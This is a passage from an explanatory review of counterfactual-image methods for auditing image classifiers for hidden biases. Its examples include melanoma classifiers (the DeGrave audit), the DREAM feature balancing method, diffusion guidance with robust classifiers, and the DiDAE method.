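$$f(G(x,c))\approx \frac{c}{10}+0.05, \qquad G(G(x,c),c_x)\approx x$$

Under the first formula, the edited image should score in the middle of the target range, which is 0.05 for $c=0$ and 0.95 for $c=9$. In the second, $c_x$ is the range containing the original photograph's score. If the generator edits the photograph and then edits the result back to its original score, it should recover the original. This requirement discourages changes that lose information, such as replacing the lesion with a different one. A discriminator also penalises images that don't look real. In one example, Scanoma gave the original image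 of a lesion a score of 0.82, the benign version 0.08 and the malignant version 0.94.

Each of the three penalties has a weight, and the weight on recovering the original photograph affects how visible the edits are. Singla and colleagues had suggested 100. DeGrave and colleagues found the edits too faint at that value, so they gradually lowered it to 3, where they judged by eye that the differences were visible and the lesion was still recognisable. With a different final value, the dermatologists might have noticed different features.

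### Features that only accompany the score

In the original method, the discriminator also receives the target score and compares the edited image with real images that have that score. A generator can pass this comparison by imitating typical high-scoring images, including features that don't affect the classifier's output. If most melanoma photographs contained a ruler, for example, the generator might add a ruler when given a higher target score, even if the ruler made no difference to the classifier. DeGrave and colleagues removed the target score from the discriminator, which now compares edited images with real images of any score.

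To test the new discriminator, the researchers first trained a melanoma classifier on ordinary images. They then put a red dot in the corner of every melanoma image used to train the generators, but not in the classifier's training images, so the classifier had no reason to depend on the dot. The generator with the original discriminator altered the dot when it changed an image, which could have led an auditor to think that the classifier relied on it. The generator with the new discriminator did not alter the dot.

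DeGrave and colleagues conclude that every attribute that differs between the benign and malignant images matters to the classifier. The test doesn't fully support this conclusion, because the generator can easily leave a dot in a corner unchanged. But if two attributes almost always occur together in real photographs, changing only one produces an unusual image, which the new discriminator may still reject. The researchers write that the generator may change skin tone and lighting together.

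### Changing everything at once

Progressive Exaggeration can change any combination of attributes, so it avoids StylEx's difficulty with attributes spread over several style coordinates. It also aims directly at a target score, so it has less trouble with classifiers that rely on many weak signals, like the cat-and-dog classifier.

The disadvantage is that the auditor can't tell how much each attribute contributed to the change in score. If the malignant image has a darker lesion, pinker skin and less hair, the auditor knows only the total rise. StylEx measures the effect of each coordinate separately.

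Progressive Exaggeration can also leave out an attribute that matters. Once darkening the lesion has brought the score to 0.95, the generator doesn't need to add another feature, even one that could have raised the score by itself. Strong, common features are therefore likely to appear often, and weaker ones may appear only in images where the strong ones can't change the score enough. As with StylEx, a feature's absence from the generated images is weak evidence that the classifier ignores it.

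The researchers trained ten generators, one for each pairing of the five classifiers with the two datasets, ISIC and Fitzpatrick17k. Training each one took between a week and a month on one graphics processor. They also retrained a generator for Scanoma to check whether the results depended on chance during training, and the same key attributes varied again.

### From free descriptions to a list of features

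Cai and Daneshjou, two dermatologists who co-wrote the study, judged the images. They saw a benign and a malignant version of the same lesion side by side, without the original. If a generator slightly blurred all its images, both versions would be blurred, so they wouldn't mistake the blur for a sign of malignancy.

Before the judging, the researchers removed pairs in which both versions fell on the same side of the classifier's threshold. The dermatologists also rejected images with visible defects. A lesion stayed in the study only if its images passed for all five classifiers, which left 100 lesions from ISIC and 92 from Fitzpatrick17k. This requirement makes the classifiers easier to compare, but it may have removed lesions with features that any one of the generators rendered badly.

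Pairing images of 192 lesions for each of five classifiers gives 960 pairs. A set of 20 pairs took about half an hour, so judging all 960 would have taken each dermatologist about 24 hours. The software shuffled the classifiers and the order of the pairs, and put the malignant version on the left or right at random. For each pair, the dermatologists first chose the image that looked more like melanoma, then recorded the differences.

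For the first 100 pairs, each dermatologist typed the differences in their own words. They also marked whether each feature was present in only one image, stronger in one image, or simply different. The researchers then grouped descriptions that meant the same thing. For example, "skin lines more prominent" and "more skin lines" both became "prominence of skin grooves". For the remaining pairs, the dermatologists could choose from these grouped descriptions or type something new.

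The dermatologists recorded whatever differences they saw, without knowing which image the classifier had scored higher. Their expectations therefore had less influence than in Google's review of the StylEx attributes, where an expert had picked the attributes in advance. In the commentary *Explaining counterfactual images*, Lang, Traynis and Liu (2023) credit the physicians' expertise with making the audit easier. Lang also led the work on StylEx.

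The researchers counted how often each of the two dermatologists noted a feature and averaged the results, so the two did not have to agree. If one noted hair in 60% of the pairs and the other never did, hair would get 30%, the same as if both had noted it in 30%. Readers therefore can't tell from the average whether both experts saw a feature or only one looked for it.

They treated a feature as pointing towards malignancy if it was stronger in the malignant image more than twice as often as in the benign one, and applied the reverse rule for benign features. For example, if hair was stronger in the malignant image in 30% of the pairs and in the benign image in 12%, it would count as a malignant feature. If the figures were 30% and 18%, it would have no main direction.

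The study uses Cohen's kappa to measure agreement between each dermatologist and each classifier about which image looked more malignant. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance and negative for less than that. The dermatologists generally agreed with the classifiers, except for ModelDerm, whose kappa was negative on dermoscopic images. Agreement was highest for Scanoma on both kinds of image, although other classifiers were more accurate. A classifier that responds to the features dermatologists expect can therefore be less accurate than one that doesn't.

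### Which features the classifiers used

The ten features that ranked highest across all five classifiers were:

| Images | Features of the lesion | Features of the surrounding skin |
|---|---|---|
| Dermoscopic | darker colour, number of colours, atypical pigment network, structureless areas, blue-white veil, regression | pinker colour, redness, brown spots, hair |
| Clinical | darker colour, browner colour, uneven colour, number of colours, redness, scale or crust | darker colour, redness, visible small blood vessels, hair |

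A pigment network is a mesh of brown lines, and regression means that part of the lesion has faded or scarred. A blue-white veil is blue pigment under a whitish film.

Darker colour in the lesion was the most common difference for every classifier and both kinds of image, and the dermatologists noted it in most of the pairs. The classifiers nearly always treated darker lesions as more likely to be melanoma, as dermatologists do. The exception was ModelDerm, which treated darker lesions in dermoscopic images as more likely to be benign. This may help explain why it did so badly on those images. Other medical signs influenced fewer classifiers. An atypical pigment network, for example, influenced DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD, while the blue-white veil was most prominent for SIIM-ISIC.

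In both rows of the table, four of the ten features belong to the skin around the lesion. DeGrave and colleagues found no dermatological literature showing that the background features they examined are commonly used as signs of melanoma. Some of these features could still carry medical information. Brown spots may reflect age or past sun exposure, which is a risk factor, and hair and skin grooves may show which part of the body is in the picture. Redness around a lesion can accompany melanoma, but also irritated harmless growths.

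The classifiers may not have used this information well, since the same feature could push scores in opposite directions. Brown spots raised the malignancy score of some classifiers and lowered that of others. Hair usually made dermoscopic images look benign to the classifiers, but could make clinical images look malignant. A reliable sign of disease should affect scores more consistently, although differences in the patients and kinds of image used for training may explain some of the inconsistency.

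In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), Daneshjou suggests that a training set might have contained many melanomas on hairy skin, which would teach a classifier to associate the two. This could explain why classifiers treated hair as a sign of malignancy in some clinical images, but in dermoscopic images hair usually had the opposite effect. Counting the training images that show hair would help settle the question, but outsiders can't do this for the two apps because the companies that make them have not published their training data.

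### Pink skin and dark skin

Pink skin was the clearest candidate for a hidden bias. The highest frequency DeGrave and colleagues report for it is 42% of the pairs, for SIIM-ISIC. Unlike redness from inflammation, the pink often covered the whole image evenly, as it would if the lighting or the camera's colour settings had changed. SIIM-ISIC also responded to darker images and cooler, bluer colours.

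Darker skin around the lesion was the second most common difference in the clinical images, and it consistently shifted the classifiers' predictions toward malignant. It was most prominent for SIIM-ISIC, which had been trained only on light skin. In some images, the darker skin formed a ring that made the lesion look larger. In others, a shadow was deeper or all the skin was darker.

The edited images can't show whether the classifiers respond to skin tone, lighting or both. If they respond to skin tone, they may give more false alarms for people with darker skin. If they respond only to lighting, these patients may still be worse off, because manufacturers have often designed cameras to reproduce light skin correctly. Researchers already knew that dermatology classifiers were less accurate on darker skin. The audit suggested a cause, although the dermatologists had not been told to look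 for one.

DeGrave and colleagues also examined images that the classifiers misclassified. Scanoma called one harmless lesion malignant partly because it was dark and had an atypical pigment network. The dermatologists on the team would also have taken a tissue sample from it. Another of Scanoma's false alarms was partly due to the lack of visible grooves in the surrounding skin, a reason that is harder to defend. ModelDerm missed a melanoma, and the edited version that it did call malignant had a lighter lesion, more redness and less hair. A dermatologist wouldn't normally expect a lighter colour to make melanoma more likely.

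### Checking the colour on real photographs

All of this evidence comes from generated images, so the researchers checked one feature without the generator. They shifted the colours of all 20,260 ISIC images with a fixed formula and recorded how each classifier's score changed. They used a colour system called CIELUV, which separates lightness from two numbers for hue and saturation, $u^*$ and $v^*$. Each edit added an offset of fixed size in a chosen direction:

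$$(u^*,v^*) \;\rightarrow\; (u^*+20\cos\theta,\; v^*+20\sin\theta)$$

The angle $\theta$ determines whether the image becomes pinker, greener or bluer. The researchers chose 20 because the change was visible but the image still looked like a plausible photograph. The formula can't add a hair or move the edge of a lesion.

The results matched the dermatologists' notes. A pinker image made DeepDerm's predictions more benign and Scanoma's more malignant, as in the generated pairs. The largest average change for any classifier and colour was a drop of 0.17 in DeepDerm's score. That drop would take a score of 0.60 to 0.43, below a threshold of 0.5, so a change in lighting could change the classification of a borderline case.

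This test is stronger evidence than the StylEx studies offer for any of their attributes, because it uses real photographs and an edit with a single, known effect. However, it covers only one feature, and the researchers write that existing tools can't reliably change most of the others, such as the pigment network, without changing something else. The formula also colours both the lesion and the skin, so the test confirms only that the classifiers respond to the photograph's overall colour, not that they respond to the surrounding skin in particular.

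Hair would be a good second test. A doctor could photograph the same lesion with the same camera and lighting before and after shaving the skin around it, then compare the classifiers' scores.

### How much of the performance the features explain

The melanoma audit doesn't show whether its list of features is complete. In *DREAM* (2025), Gadgil, DeGrave and colleagues developed a way to estimate how complete such a list is. They examined two classifiers that predict patient characteristics instead of disease. One predicted race from chest X-rays (AUC about 0.96), and the other predicted sex from dermoscopic images of skin lesions (AUC about 0.78).

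The researchers used several methods, including counterfactual images, to look for features that the classifiers might use. For sex, the candidates included hair, redness, rulers, stickers and the patient's age. They then used removal via balancing to estimate how much of the classifiers' performance depended on these features. This technique gives some test images more weight than others, so that the feature no longer differs between men and women, and leaves the images and the classifier unchanged.

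Suppose a test set has 100 images of men and 100 of women, and hair is visible in 60 of the men's images and 20 of the women's. Each image gets a weight of 1 divided by the probability of the patient's sex given whether hair is visible. Of the 80 images with hair, 60 show men, so the probability of "man" is 0.75 and each of those 60 images gets a weight of 1.33.

| | Images | Weight of each | Total weight |
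|---|---|---|---|
| Men, hair | 60 | 1.33 | 80 |
| Women, hair | 20 | 4 | 80 |
| Men, no hair | 40 | 3 | 120 |
| Women, no hair | 80 | 1.5 | 120 |

After weighting, hair is equally common in both sexes and can't help to tell them apart. If the classifier had relied only on hair, its AUC would fall to 0.5. The share of performance that a feature explains is the drop in AUC divided by the largest possible drop:

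$$\text{share}=\frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{original}}-\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{balanced}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{original}}-0.5}$$

With several features, the researchers estimate the probabilities by logistic regression, a standard statistical model, and balance all the features together.

The features explained about 42% of the performance on skin images and about 15% on X-rays. By the formula, balancing every feature the researchers found would lower the sex classifier's AUC from 0.78 to about 0.66 and the race classifier's from 0.96 to about 0.89. The race classifier would still be very accurate, which fits the finding by Gichoya and colleagues that information about race is spread throughout an X-ray.

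Hair probably accounts for most of the share for skin images. In an earlier analysis, Gadgil and colleagues put the total at about 44%, with hair alone explaining about 37%. Hair's large contribution is unsurprising because men tend to have more body hair. Rulers, redness and age each explained a small part.

The shares are estimates and could be too high or too low. Balancing hair also partly balances anything that varies with it, such as the body part in the picture, so hair's share can be too high because it includes those effects. The researchers labelled 1,000 images by hand and used classifiers to label the rest. Mistakes in the labels would leave some of the difference in place, which would make a share too low. The shares also depend on the test set. Stickers explained almost nothing, but only two test images had one. In a hospital that often uses stickers, the same classifier might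 make many mistakes because of them.

Adding a sticker could change a classifier's score a great deal even if stickers explain none of its accuracy on a particular test set. An auditor looking for hidden biases therefore needs to know the effect of the edit as well as the feature's share of performance, because a rare feature can cause serious errors when the classifier is used at a new hospital.

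Gadgil and colleagues also showed that an association between sex and melanoma in the training data can cause such errors. They selected training images in which the two were associated, then tested the classifiers on images with the opposite association. When the association was moderate, the AUC was about 6% lower than for classifiers trained and tested on images with no association. When sex predicted melanoma perfectly in training, performance collapsed. Moderate reversals can happen in practice, because melanoma was more common among women in some of the ISIC collections and among men in others.

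The figures of 42% and 15% don't apply directly to the melanoma audit. Dermatologists know how to recognise melanoma, so they can probably name more of what a melanoma classifier uses than of what a sex classifier uses. DeGrave and colleagues don't report a comparable figure, but they could have calculated one by labelling their features in real photographs and balancing them between melanomas and harmless lesions. If the AUC stayed high, the classifier would have to be using something not on their list.

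### Features that nobody can name

The audit records a feature only if a dermatologist notices it and can describe it. DeGrave and colleagues let the dermatologists use any words they liked, to avoid limiting the results to established medical signs. They acknowledge that human biases may still hide patterns that only a classifier would use. For example, a faint change in texture could raise the score in every pair without appearing in the notes.

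A related weakness is that the reported frequencies depend on how easy a feature is to see as well as on how much it affects the classifier. A dermatologist will notice a lesion turning from light brown to black in almost every pair, but may overlook a slight change in sharpness that has a larger effect on the score. The researchers acknowledge this. The frequencies are therefore a poor basis for deciding which bias to correct first.

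Training affects what people notice, too. Dermatologists have precise names for patterns inside a lesion and fewer for the properties of a photograph. They described the pink colour in plain words, but it took the colour experiment to support the idea that lighting or camera settings caused it. A photographer might have suspected the camera's white balance immediately, and someone who works with image compression might notice blocky edges that a doctor would ignore. Switching to a ready-made list after the first 100 pairs may have narrowed the dermatologists' attention further, although they could still add new features.

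DeGrave and colleagues also warn that their audit gives little information about features that seldom appear in the photographs, such as patches. They mention rulers and dark corners as typical artefacts of dermoscopic images, yet neither is among the ten leading features. The classifiers may not use these artefacts, or the generator may have had easier ways to change the score. The artefacts may also have been too rare among the 100 dermoscopic lesions to reach the top ten. An auditor who already suspects that rulers matter could paste one onto real photographs and measure the change in the score.

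## Counterfactual images from diffusion models

The melanoma audit needed ten generators to examine five classifiers, and StylEx also needs a new generator for each classifier. In *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) consider training so many generators impractical for anyone who wants to explain several large classifiers. They also point out that Lang and colleagues never showed StylEx working on ImageNet, whose photographs span 1,000 categories, from coral reefs to mashed potato. Bau and colleagues had found that GANs left out people and cars even when they only had to generate one kind of scene, pictures of churches.

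Diffusion models handle varied images better. They also learn from photographs alone, so one diffusion model can serve every classifier that works on the same kind of image, and the classifier is needed only when someone edits a photograph. But diffusion models have nothing like the style coordinates of StyleGAN2, so the first diffusion methods did not change one attribute at a time.

### Steering the removal of noise

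The usual technique is classifier guidance, which nudges the diffusion model towards a chosen label each time it removes some noise. Augustin and colleagues use 200 noise levels. To edit a photograph $x$ so that the classifier gives it the label $y$, their method works as follows:

1. Add noise to the photograph up to level 100, which is halfway. The noisy image at level $t$ is $x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as $t$ rises.
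2. Let the diffusion model estimate the noise in $x_t$. The model also returns the average $\mu_\theta$ and the spread $\Sigma_\theta$ of the slightly cleaner images that could come next.
3. Subtract all the estimated noise at once to get a preview of the finished picture, $\hat x_0=(x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta)/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the estimate. An ordinary classifier has never seen noisy images, so it gets the preview instead.
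4. Compute how small changes to $x_t$ would affect the log-probability of $y$ for the preview, and how they would affect the preview's distance $d$ from the original photograph.
5. Shift the average in the direction that raises the log-probability and keeps the distance small:

$$\mu_t=\mu_\theta+\Sigma_\theta\,\nabla_{x_t}\Big[\lambda_c\log p(y\mid\hat x_0)-\lambda_d\,d(x,\hat x_0)\Big]$$

6. Draw the next, slightly cleaner image at random from around $\mu_t$, and return to step 2 until no noise remains.

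The gradient $\nabla_{x_t}$ is a list of numbers that shows how changing each pixel value affects the quantity in brackets. The weights $\lambda_c$ and $\lambda_d$ set the balance between changing the label and preserving the photograph. Augustin and colleagues found no pair of weights that worked for every image, because the gradients differ greatly in length, so they rescale each gradient to the same length before combining them. After rescaling, weights of 0.1 and 0.15 worked across images and classifiers.

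The diffusion model was trained on ImageNet photographs without their labels, so that any features of the target class would have to come from the classifier.

### Why an ordinary gradient changes so little

Guidance with an ordinary classifier tends to produce adversarial examples. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, each with 256 possible levels. Suppose that moving any one value by a single level, in the right direction, raises the target logit by 0.00005. Moving all of them would then raise it by almost 10 without a visible difference. Changing the shape of an animal's ears might raise the logit by less and would alter the picture far more. The gradient therefore leads towards the tiny changes across many pixels, and the penalty for distance favours them too.

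Augustin and colleagues demonstrated this with a Swin Transformer, an accurate modern classifier. Guided only by the classifier's gradient, the diffusion model turned a photograph of a ladybird into an image that the classifier labelled "weevil" with probability 0.99, but the image showed no meaningful change. Removing noise did not prevent this, even though the classifier saw only the previews.

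According to *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (Farid, Schrodi and colleagues, 2023), DiME (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2022) produces a complete clean image at every step and computes the classifier's gradient on that image. A clean image is closer to what the classifier saw in training, but the gradient still comes from an ordinary classifier, and ordinary classifiers have adversarial examples on clean photographs too. DiME is also slow, because each step requires running the rest of the noise removal. Starting from level 100, it would take 100 + 99 + … + 1 = 5,050 rounds of noise removal instead of 100.

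Augustin and colleagues instead add a second, adversarially robust classifier. Developers train such a classifier on images altered to fool it, so that tiny changes no longer affect its output. Raising its score then takes changes that people can see. Robust classifiers are usually less accurate. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Väth, Frühwald and colleagues, 2023) lists the robust classifier's accuracy on ImageNet as 57.9%, compared with 87.3% for a Swin Transformer.

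The method combines the two gradients with a cone projection. It takes the robust classifier's gradient and moves it to the nearest direction within 30° of the gradient of the classifier under study. If $v$ is the direction of the studied classifier's gradient, and $w_\perp$ is the part of the robust gradient at right angles to it, scaled to length 1, the result is

$$u=\cos 30^\circ\, v+\sin 30^\circ\, w_\perp\approx 0.87\,v+0.5\,w_\perp$$

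unless the two gradients are already within 30° of each other, in which case the robust one stays as it is. A small enough step in this direction always raises the studied classifier's score, because the angle to $v$ is below 90°.

### Which classifier do the images explain?

Farid and colleagues argue that the edited images mostly reflect the robust classifier. They compared the two classifiers' gradients while editing 100 images and found that the angle between them exceeded 60° about 97.73% of the time. They expected this, because two random directions in a space with 196,608 dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. The method therefore uses the combined direction nearly all the time. When they removed the studied classifier and used only the robust one, the edited images in their examples changed little. They conclude that nobody can attribute the edits to the studied classifier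 alone.

This seems to conflict with the formula, in which the studied classifier has a larger share (0.87) than the robust classifier (0.5). The studied classifier's share probably consists mostly of fine patterns that raise the score without visibly changing the image, so the visible changes would come from the robust classifier's smaller share.

This is a serious problem for someone looking for hidden biases. If the classifier being studied relies on grass to recognise cows and the robust one doesn't, the edited image may show better horns and no grass. If only the robust classifier relies on grass, every classifier examined with its help may appear to have the bias.

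Some evidence suggests that the edits do depend on the classifier. Augustin and colleagues edited photographs for three ordinary classifiers and report that the images of churches and stupas had different roofs and towers for each. But Farid and colleagues found with their own method that the random noise alone affects which features appear. A fair comparison would need several runs for each classifier, to check that the roofs differ more between classifiers than between runs of the same classifier.

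In a user study by Augustin and colleagues, twenty people judged 62.0% of the images from the new method to contain meaningful changes, compared with 48.4% and 38.7% for two other methods. One of those two works only with robust classifiers, so the researchers used a robust classifier for all three methods and left out the cone projection. The study therefore doesn't show how well the new method works with the cone projection on a non-robust classifier.

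Farid and colleagues remove the second classifier. Their diffusion model can take a label as input, so it estimates the noise twice, once with the target label and once without. The difference between the estimates gives a direction towards the label. The method edits a compressed version of the image and, in each cell, compares this direction with the gradient of the classifier being studied. Where the angle between the two is above about 50°, it sets the classifier's gradient to zero. The diffusion model can therefore block parts of the gradient, but it adds no guidance of its own towards the label.

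On ImageNet, the filter reduced the share of images that reached the target label from 98.4% to 83.1%, but made the images more realistic (FID fell from 21.7 to 14.0). Some of the images that no longer reached the target label were probably adversarial. But the filter may also remove real evidence of a bias. For example, a diffusion model may learn what horses look like without associating them with a copyright tag, and the filter would then block the part of the gradient that adds one.

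Farid and colleagues also applied their method to photographs misclassified by ResNet-50, a widely used ImageNet classifier. They edited the photographs until the classifier gave the correct label. Young bald eagles gained white heads, which suggested that the classifier depended on a feature that only adults have. The researchers then collected 50 real photographs for each suspected weakness. ResNet-50 misclassified 88% of the young eagles, 74% of the painted wooden spoons, which it tended to label as maracas, and 48% of the closed-toe sandals, which it confused with running shoes. Because these error rates come from real photographs, they are good evidence that the classifier has these weaknesses. They don't prove that it misclassifies young eagles because they lack white heads, since young eagles also differ from adults in other ways.

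### Can specialists tell generated retinas from real ones?

Philipp Berens's group in Tübingen applied the cone projection to photographs of the retina. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals* (2025), Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues set out to generate images that show how a patient's eye would look with or without diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease caused by diabetes. They suggest using such images to teach patients and clinicians as well as to explain classifiers.

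They trained an ordinary and a robust ResNet-50 on 46,921 photographs from a screening programme. Both classifiers separate eyes with at least moderate disease from the rest:

| Classifier | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.39% | 80.67% |
| Robust | 90.03% | 74.35% |

The plain accuracies overstate how well both classifiers perform. About 89.5% of the test images show no disease or only mild disease, so a program that always answered "normal" would score about 89.5%. The same program would score 50% on balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracies for the two classes.

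The diffusion model was trained on the same photographs and 2,631 others, most of them of diseased eyes. Six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers, two of whom co-wrote the paper, then tried to spot the generated images. Each question showed two real photographs and one generated image, all of the same class, for up to 20 seconds. The participants picked out the diffusion images 36.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 31.7% to 41.1%), compared with the 33% expected from guessing. Images from an older method, which changes pixels directly without a diffusion model, were much easier to spot. The ophthalmologists picked them out 90.4% of the time and the AI researchers 80.6%.

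Generated healthy eyes were easier to identify as generated than diseased ones. Ilanchezian and colleagues suggest this is because the diffusion model smooths the image when it removes signs of disease and sometimes leaves traces. The method did less well on OCT scans, which show the retina in cross-section. Specialists could identify the generated scans more often than chance.

In a second test, five ophthalmologists looked for disease in 20 real and 20 generated images. They gave the intended answer for 81% of the real ones and 78% of the generated ones. The researchers had chosen generated images that most participants in the first test had failed to identify as generated, so the result applies to the more convincing ones. With 100 answers for each kind of image, the study could also have missed a moderate difference.

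These tests show that the images are realistic and contain recognisable signs of disease, but they give much less information about the classifier. If the ordinary classifier relied partly on how a particular camera renders colour, an image with textbook bleeding could still change its prediction, and ophthalmologists would approve of the image. The lesions added to healthy eyes were hardly noticeable when the ordinary classifier alone guided the edits, clear when the robust classifier alone did, and almost as clear with the cone projection. This fits Farid and colleagues' argument that the visible changes come mainly from the robust classifier.

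The number of lesions also depended on the penalty for distance from the original photograph, which the researchers chose. As they lowered it from 0.7 to 0.3, the lesions became larger, sharper and more numerous. At 0.2, the blood vessels changed as well. The classifier labeled nearly all the images "diseased" at every setting from 0.7 to 0.3, so a viewer can't tell from one image how much disease is needed for that label.

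### Changing one attribute without a new generator

Two 2026 papers from Berlin return to editing single attributes. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, January 2026) introduced the method, DiDAE, and *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, October 2026) extended it. DiDAE relies on a foundation model (a large, reusable model trained on broad data), such as CLIP.

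The foundation model turns a photograph into a list of numbers $z$ and never changes. A diffusion model learns to turn $z$ back into an image. Since $z$ doesn't record everything, the method also works out which noise would make the diffusion model reproduce the given photograph. This noise carries details such as pose and texture. An edit changes $z$, keeps the noise and generates the image again:

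$$z'=z+\delta_k v_k$$

The direction $v_k$ should correspond to one visible attribute, much as a style coordinate does in StylEx, and $\delta_k$ is the size of the change. The directions come from a dictionary. If people have labelled attributes in a set of images, an algorithm can align the directions with the labels. Without labels, it can use the directions in which $z$ varies most, although these may mix attributes. On synthetic images of a small square, they separated the square's brightness from the background's but mixed the square's horizontal and vertical positions. The October paper adds sparse autoencoders, which learn a much larger dictionary and represent each image with only a few of its entries.

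To choose useful edits, the method approximates the classifier by a weighted sum $w\cdot z$, whose sign gives the label. The January version moves $z$ along $v_k$ until this score has the same size and the opposite sign:

$$\delta_k=-\frac{2\,w\cdot z}{w\cdot v_k}$$

Suppose the score is 3 and a change of 1 along $v_k$ adds 0.5 to it. The formula gives a change of −12, which takes the score to −3. But if this attribute ranges only from −4 to 4 in real photographs, the edit is far outside what the diffusion model has learned to generate. The October version stops the edit at the end of the observed range. If the photograph starts at 1, the change is −5 and the score falls only to 0.5, so the label probably stays the same. The picture is more believable, and the modest effect on the score is still informative.

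The method is fast because none of these steps requires a gradient at editing time. A new classifier requires a new approximation but no new generator. A trained diffusion model and a dictionary for everyday photographs are available to download.

The October paper compares DiDAE with several methods that use gradients, including FastDiME (a faster version of DiME) and SCE (an earlier method that Bender also worked on). The flip rates in the table count only images that also change a second classifier's prediction. The researchers train this second classifier from scratch to imitate the first, because many adversarial patterns work only on the network they were made for.

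| Method | Squares: flip rate | Squares: images per second | Blond hair: flip rate | Blond hair: images per second | Tumours: flip rate | Tumours: images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 8.0% | 0.03 | 19.5% | 0.02 | 49.5% | 0.02 |
| FastDiME | 6.9% | 2.4 | 8.4% | 1.5 | 34.6% | 0.43 |
| SCE | 92.1% | 0.02 | 96.5% | 0.02 | 43.0% | 0.02 |
| DiDAE | 81.9% | 47.8 | 58.9% | 14.3 | 58.3% | 0.35 |

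DiDAE is about 2,400 times as fast as SCE on the synthetic squares but only 17 times as fast on microscope images of tissue, where FastDiME is slightly faster than DiDAE. On photographs of faces, SCE flips many more labels than DiDAE. Bender and colleagues report that SCE often does so by painting masks and textures that no longer look like a face, and that DiME relies on faint, low-contrast changes. DiDAE's edits to faces are more varied, with a diversity score of 71.8% compared with 22.8% for SCE.

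In the January paper, DiDAE made up to 64 images per second, with flip rates of 17.5% on squares and 42.0% on faces. SCE's rates were more than twice as high, at 36.0% and 92.0%, though Bender and Morik call its lead slight. A better method can't explain all of DiDAE's rise between January and October. The way of measuring must also have changed, because SCE's rate on squares rose too, from 36.0% to 92.1%.

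The October version can also search an entire dictionary for the attributes that matter to a classifier. It first finds the few directions that the approximation depends on and generates edits along them. It counts an edit only if the real classifier's output changes and the foundation model confirms that the intended attribute changed. The second check matters because the approximation can be badly wrong. For one classifier, moving along one direction changed the approximate label of 309 images, but only four of the generated images passed.

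Bender and colleagues used a public dictionary of 6,144 directions to examine a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars. The top direction changed the body of the car, which is a legitimate feature. The second changed rail tracks, with 40 confirmed flips, and the third changed graffiti. Other researchers had already reported graffiti as a spurious feature for freight cars, but Bender and colleagues describe the tracks as a new discovery.

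If so, the method revealed a bias that nobody had suspected. The evidence for this bias is less clear than the ranking suggests. The "tracks" edits often redrew the whole scene as a view down the rails, sometimes with no car at all. The classifier labelled such an empty track "freight car", but it had to choose one of its two labels. Among real test photographs with tracks, it misclassified 1 of 28 freight cars and 1 of 17 passenger cars, so any reliance on tracks rarely led to a mistake in those photographs.

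The method also brings back a problem that StylEx set out to solve, because the foundation model and the diffusion model are trained without the classifier under study. If that classifier relies on tiny specks in a retina and the foundation model doesn't record them in $z$, no direction in the dictionary can add or remove the specks. The noise may still reproduce them in every edited image, so the reconstruction would look perfect even though $z$ is missing them.

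### How good images can give a wrong explanation

Researchers usually judge counterfactual images by four properties:

- Validity is whether the classifier gives the edited image the target label. The flip rate measures it.
- Closeness is how little the image has changed, either in its pixel values or by LPIPS.
- Realism is how much the edited images resemble real ones, and FID is the usual measure.
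- Diversity is how much several edits of the same photograph differ from each other.

Each measure can mislead. FID favours methods that hardly change anything, because an almost untouched photograph still looks like a photograph. Farid and colleagues correct for this by comparing the edited images with a different set of originals. When they edited smiles on faces, the plain FID was 3.2 for a method called ACE and 13.6 for theirs. With the correction, the figures were 20.2 and 25.8, so ACE's lead shrank by almost half. Pixel distances rise when a method compresses and redraws the image, because this changes many fine details that nobody notices. Diversity can rise simply because the random noise differs between runs.

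Farid and colleagues also warn about a measure that counts how many attributes of a face an edit changes, where fewer is better. If a classifier uses make-up to recognise smiles, a faithful edit should change the make-up too, but the measure would penalise the extra change.

An adversarial example scores well on validity, closeness and realism. Väth and colleagues use a committee of other classifiers trained on the same dataset to catch such images. They count an edit as a true counterfactual only if it is a realistic example of the target class, and they use the committee's agreement in place of human judgement. This rule is sensible for pictures of leopards, but it can reject the images that reveal a bias.

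Suppose a classifier labels an image "horse" if it sees either a horse or a copyright tag, and the other classifiers ignore the tag. Three edits to a photograph of a car would score like this:

| Edit | Flips the label | Close to the original | Looks realistic | Other classifiers agree | Reveals the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible pattern | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Horse in place of the car | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
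| Tag in the corner | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

The invisible pattern and the tag get identical results on the first four measures. The committee rejects both and accepts the horse, but adding the horse would have changed any competent classifier's prediction, so it reveals nothing specific to this one. A diffusion model that draws convincing examples of every label could therefore have an excellent flip rate and realistic images without revealing any bias.

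Bender and Morik's second classifier avoids part of this problem. Because it learns to imitate the classifier under study, it should learn to respond to the tag too, and would then accept the third edit. But some adversarial patterns work on many networks, and Bender and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can't detect these. They give more weight to whether retraining on the edited images makes the classifier more accurate on real images.

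A more direct check is to change the classifier and see whether the edits change too. Väth and colleagues included a network with random weights among the classifiers they tested. This network has learned nothing about leopards, so any clearer leopard spots in its edited images must come from the robust classifier or the diffusion model. None of the images made for it with the cone projection reached the target label, so the problem can be detected from the flip rate in this extreme case. The flip rate would not reveal the problem if the method added spots for two trained classifiers that both recognise leopards, one by the spots and the other by the grass.

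## Systems that put the bias into words and test it

StylEx and most of the diffusion-based methods return edited images, and a person has to compare many of them and guess what the edits have in common. These guesses can be vague, such as "bright", "skin" and "light" in van de Geijn and colleagues' naming study. Several systems instead have a language model state a hypothesis, such as "glasses make the label 'old' more likely". They then change that feature in photographs and measure how the classifier responds.

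### From edited images to a hypothesis

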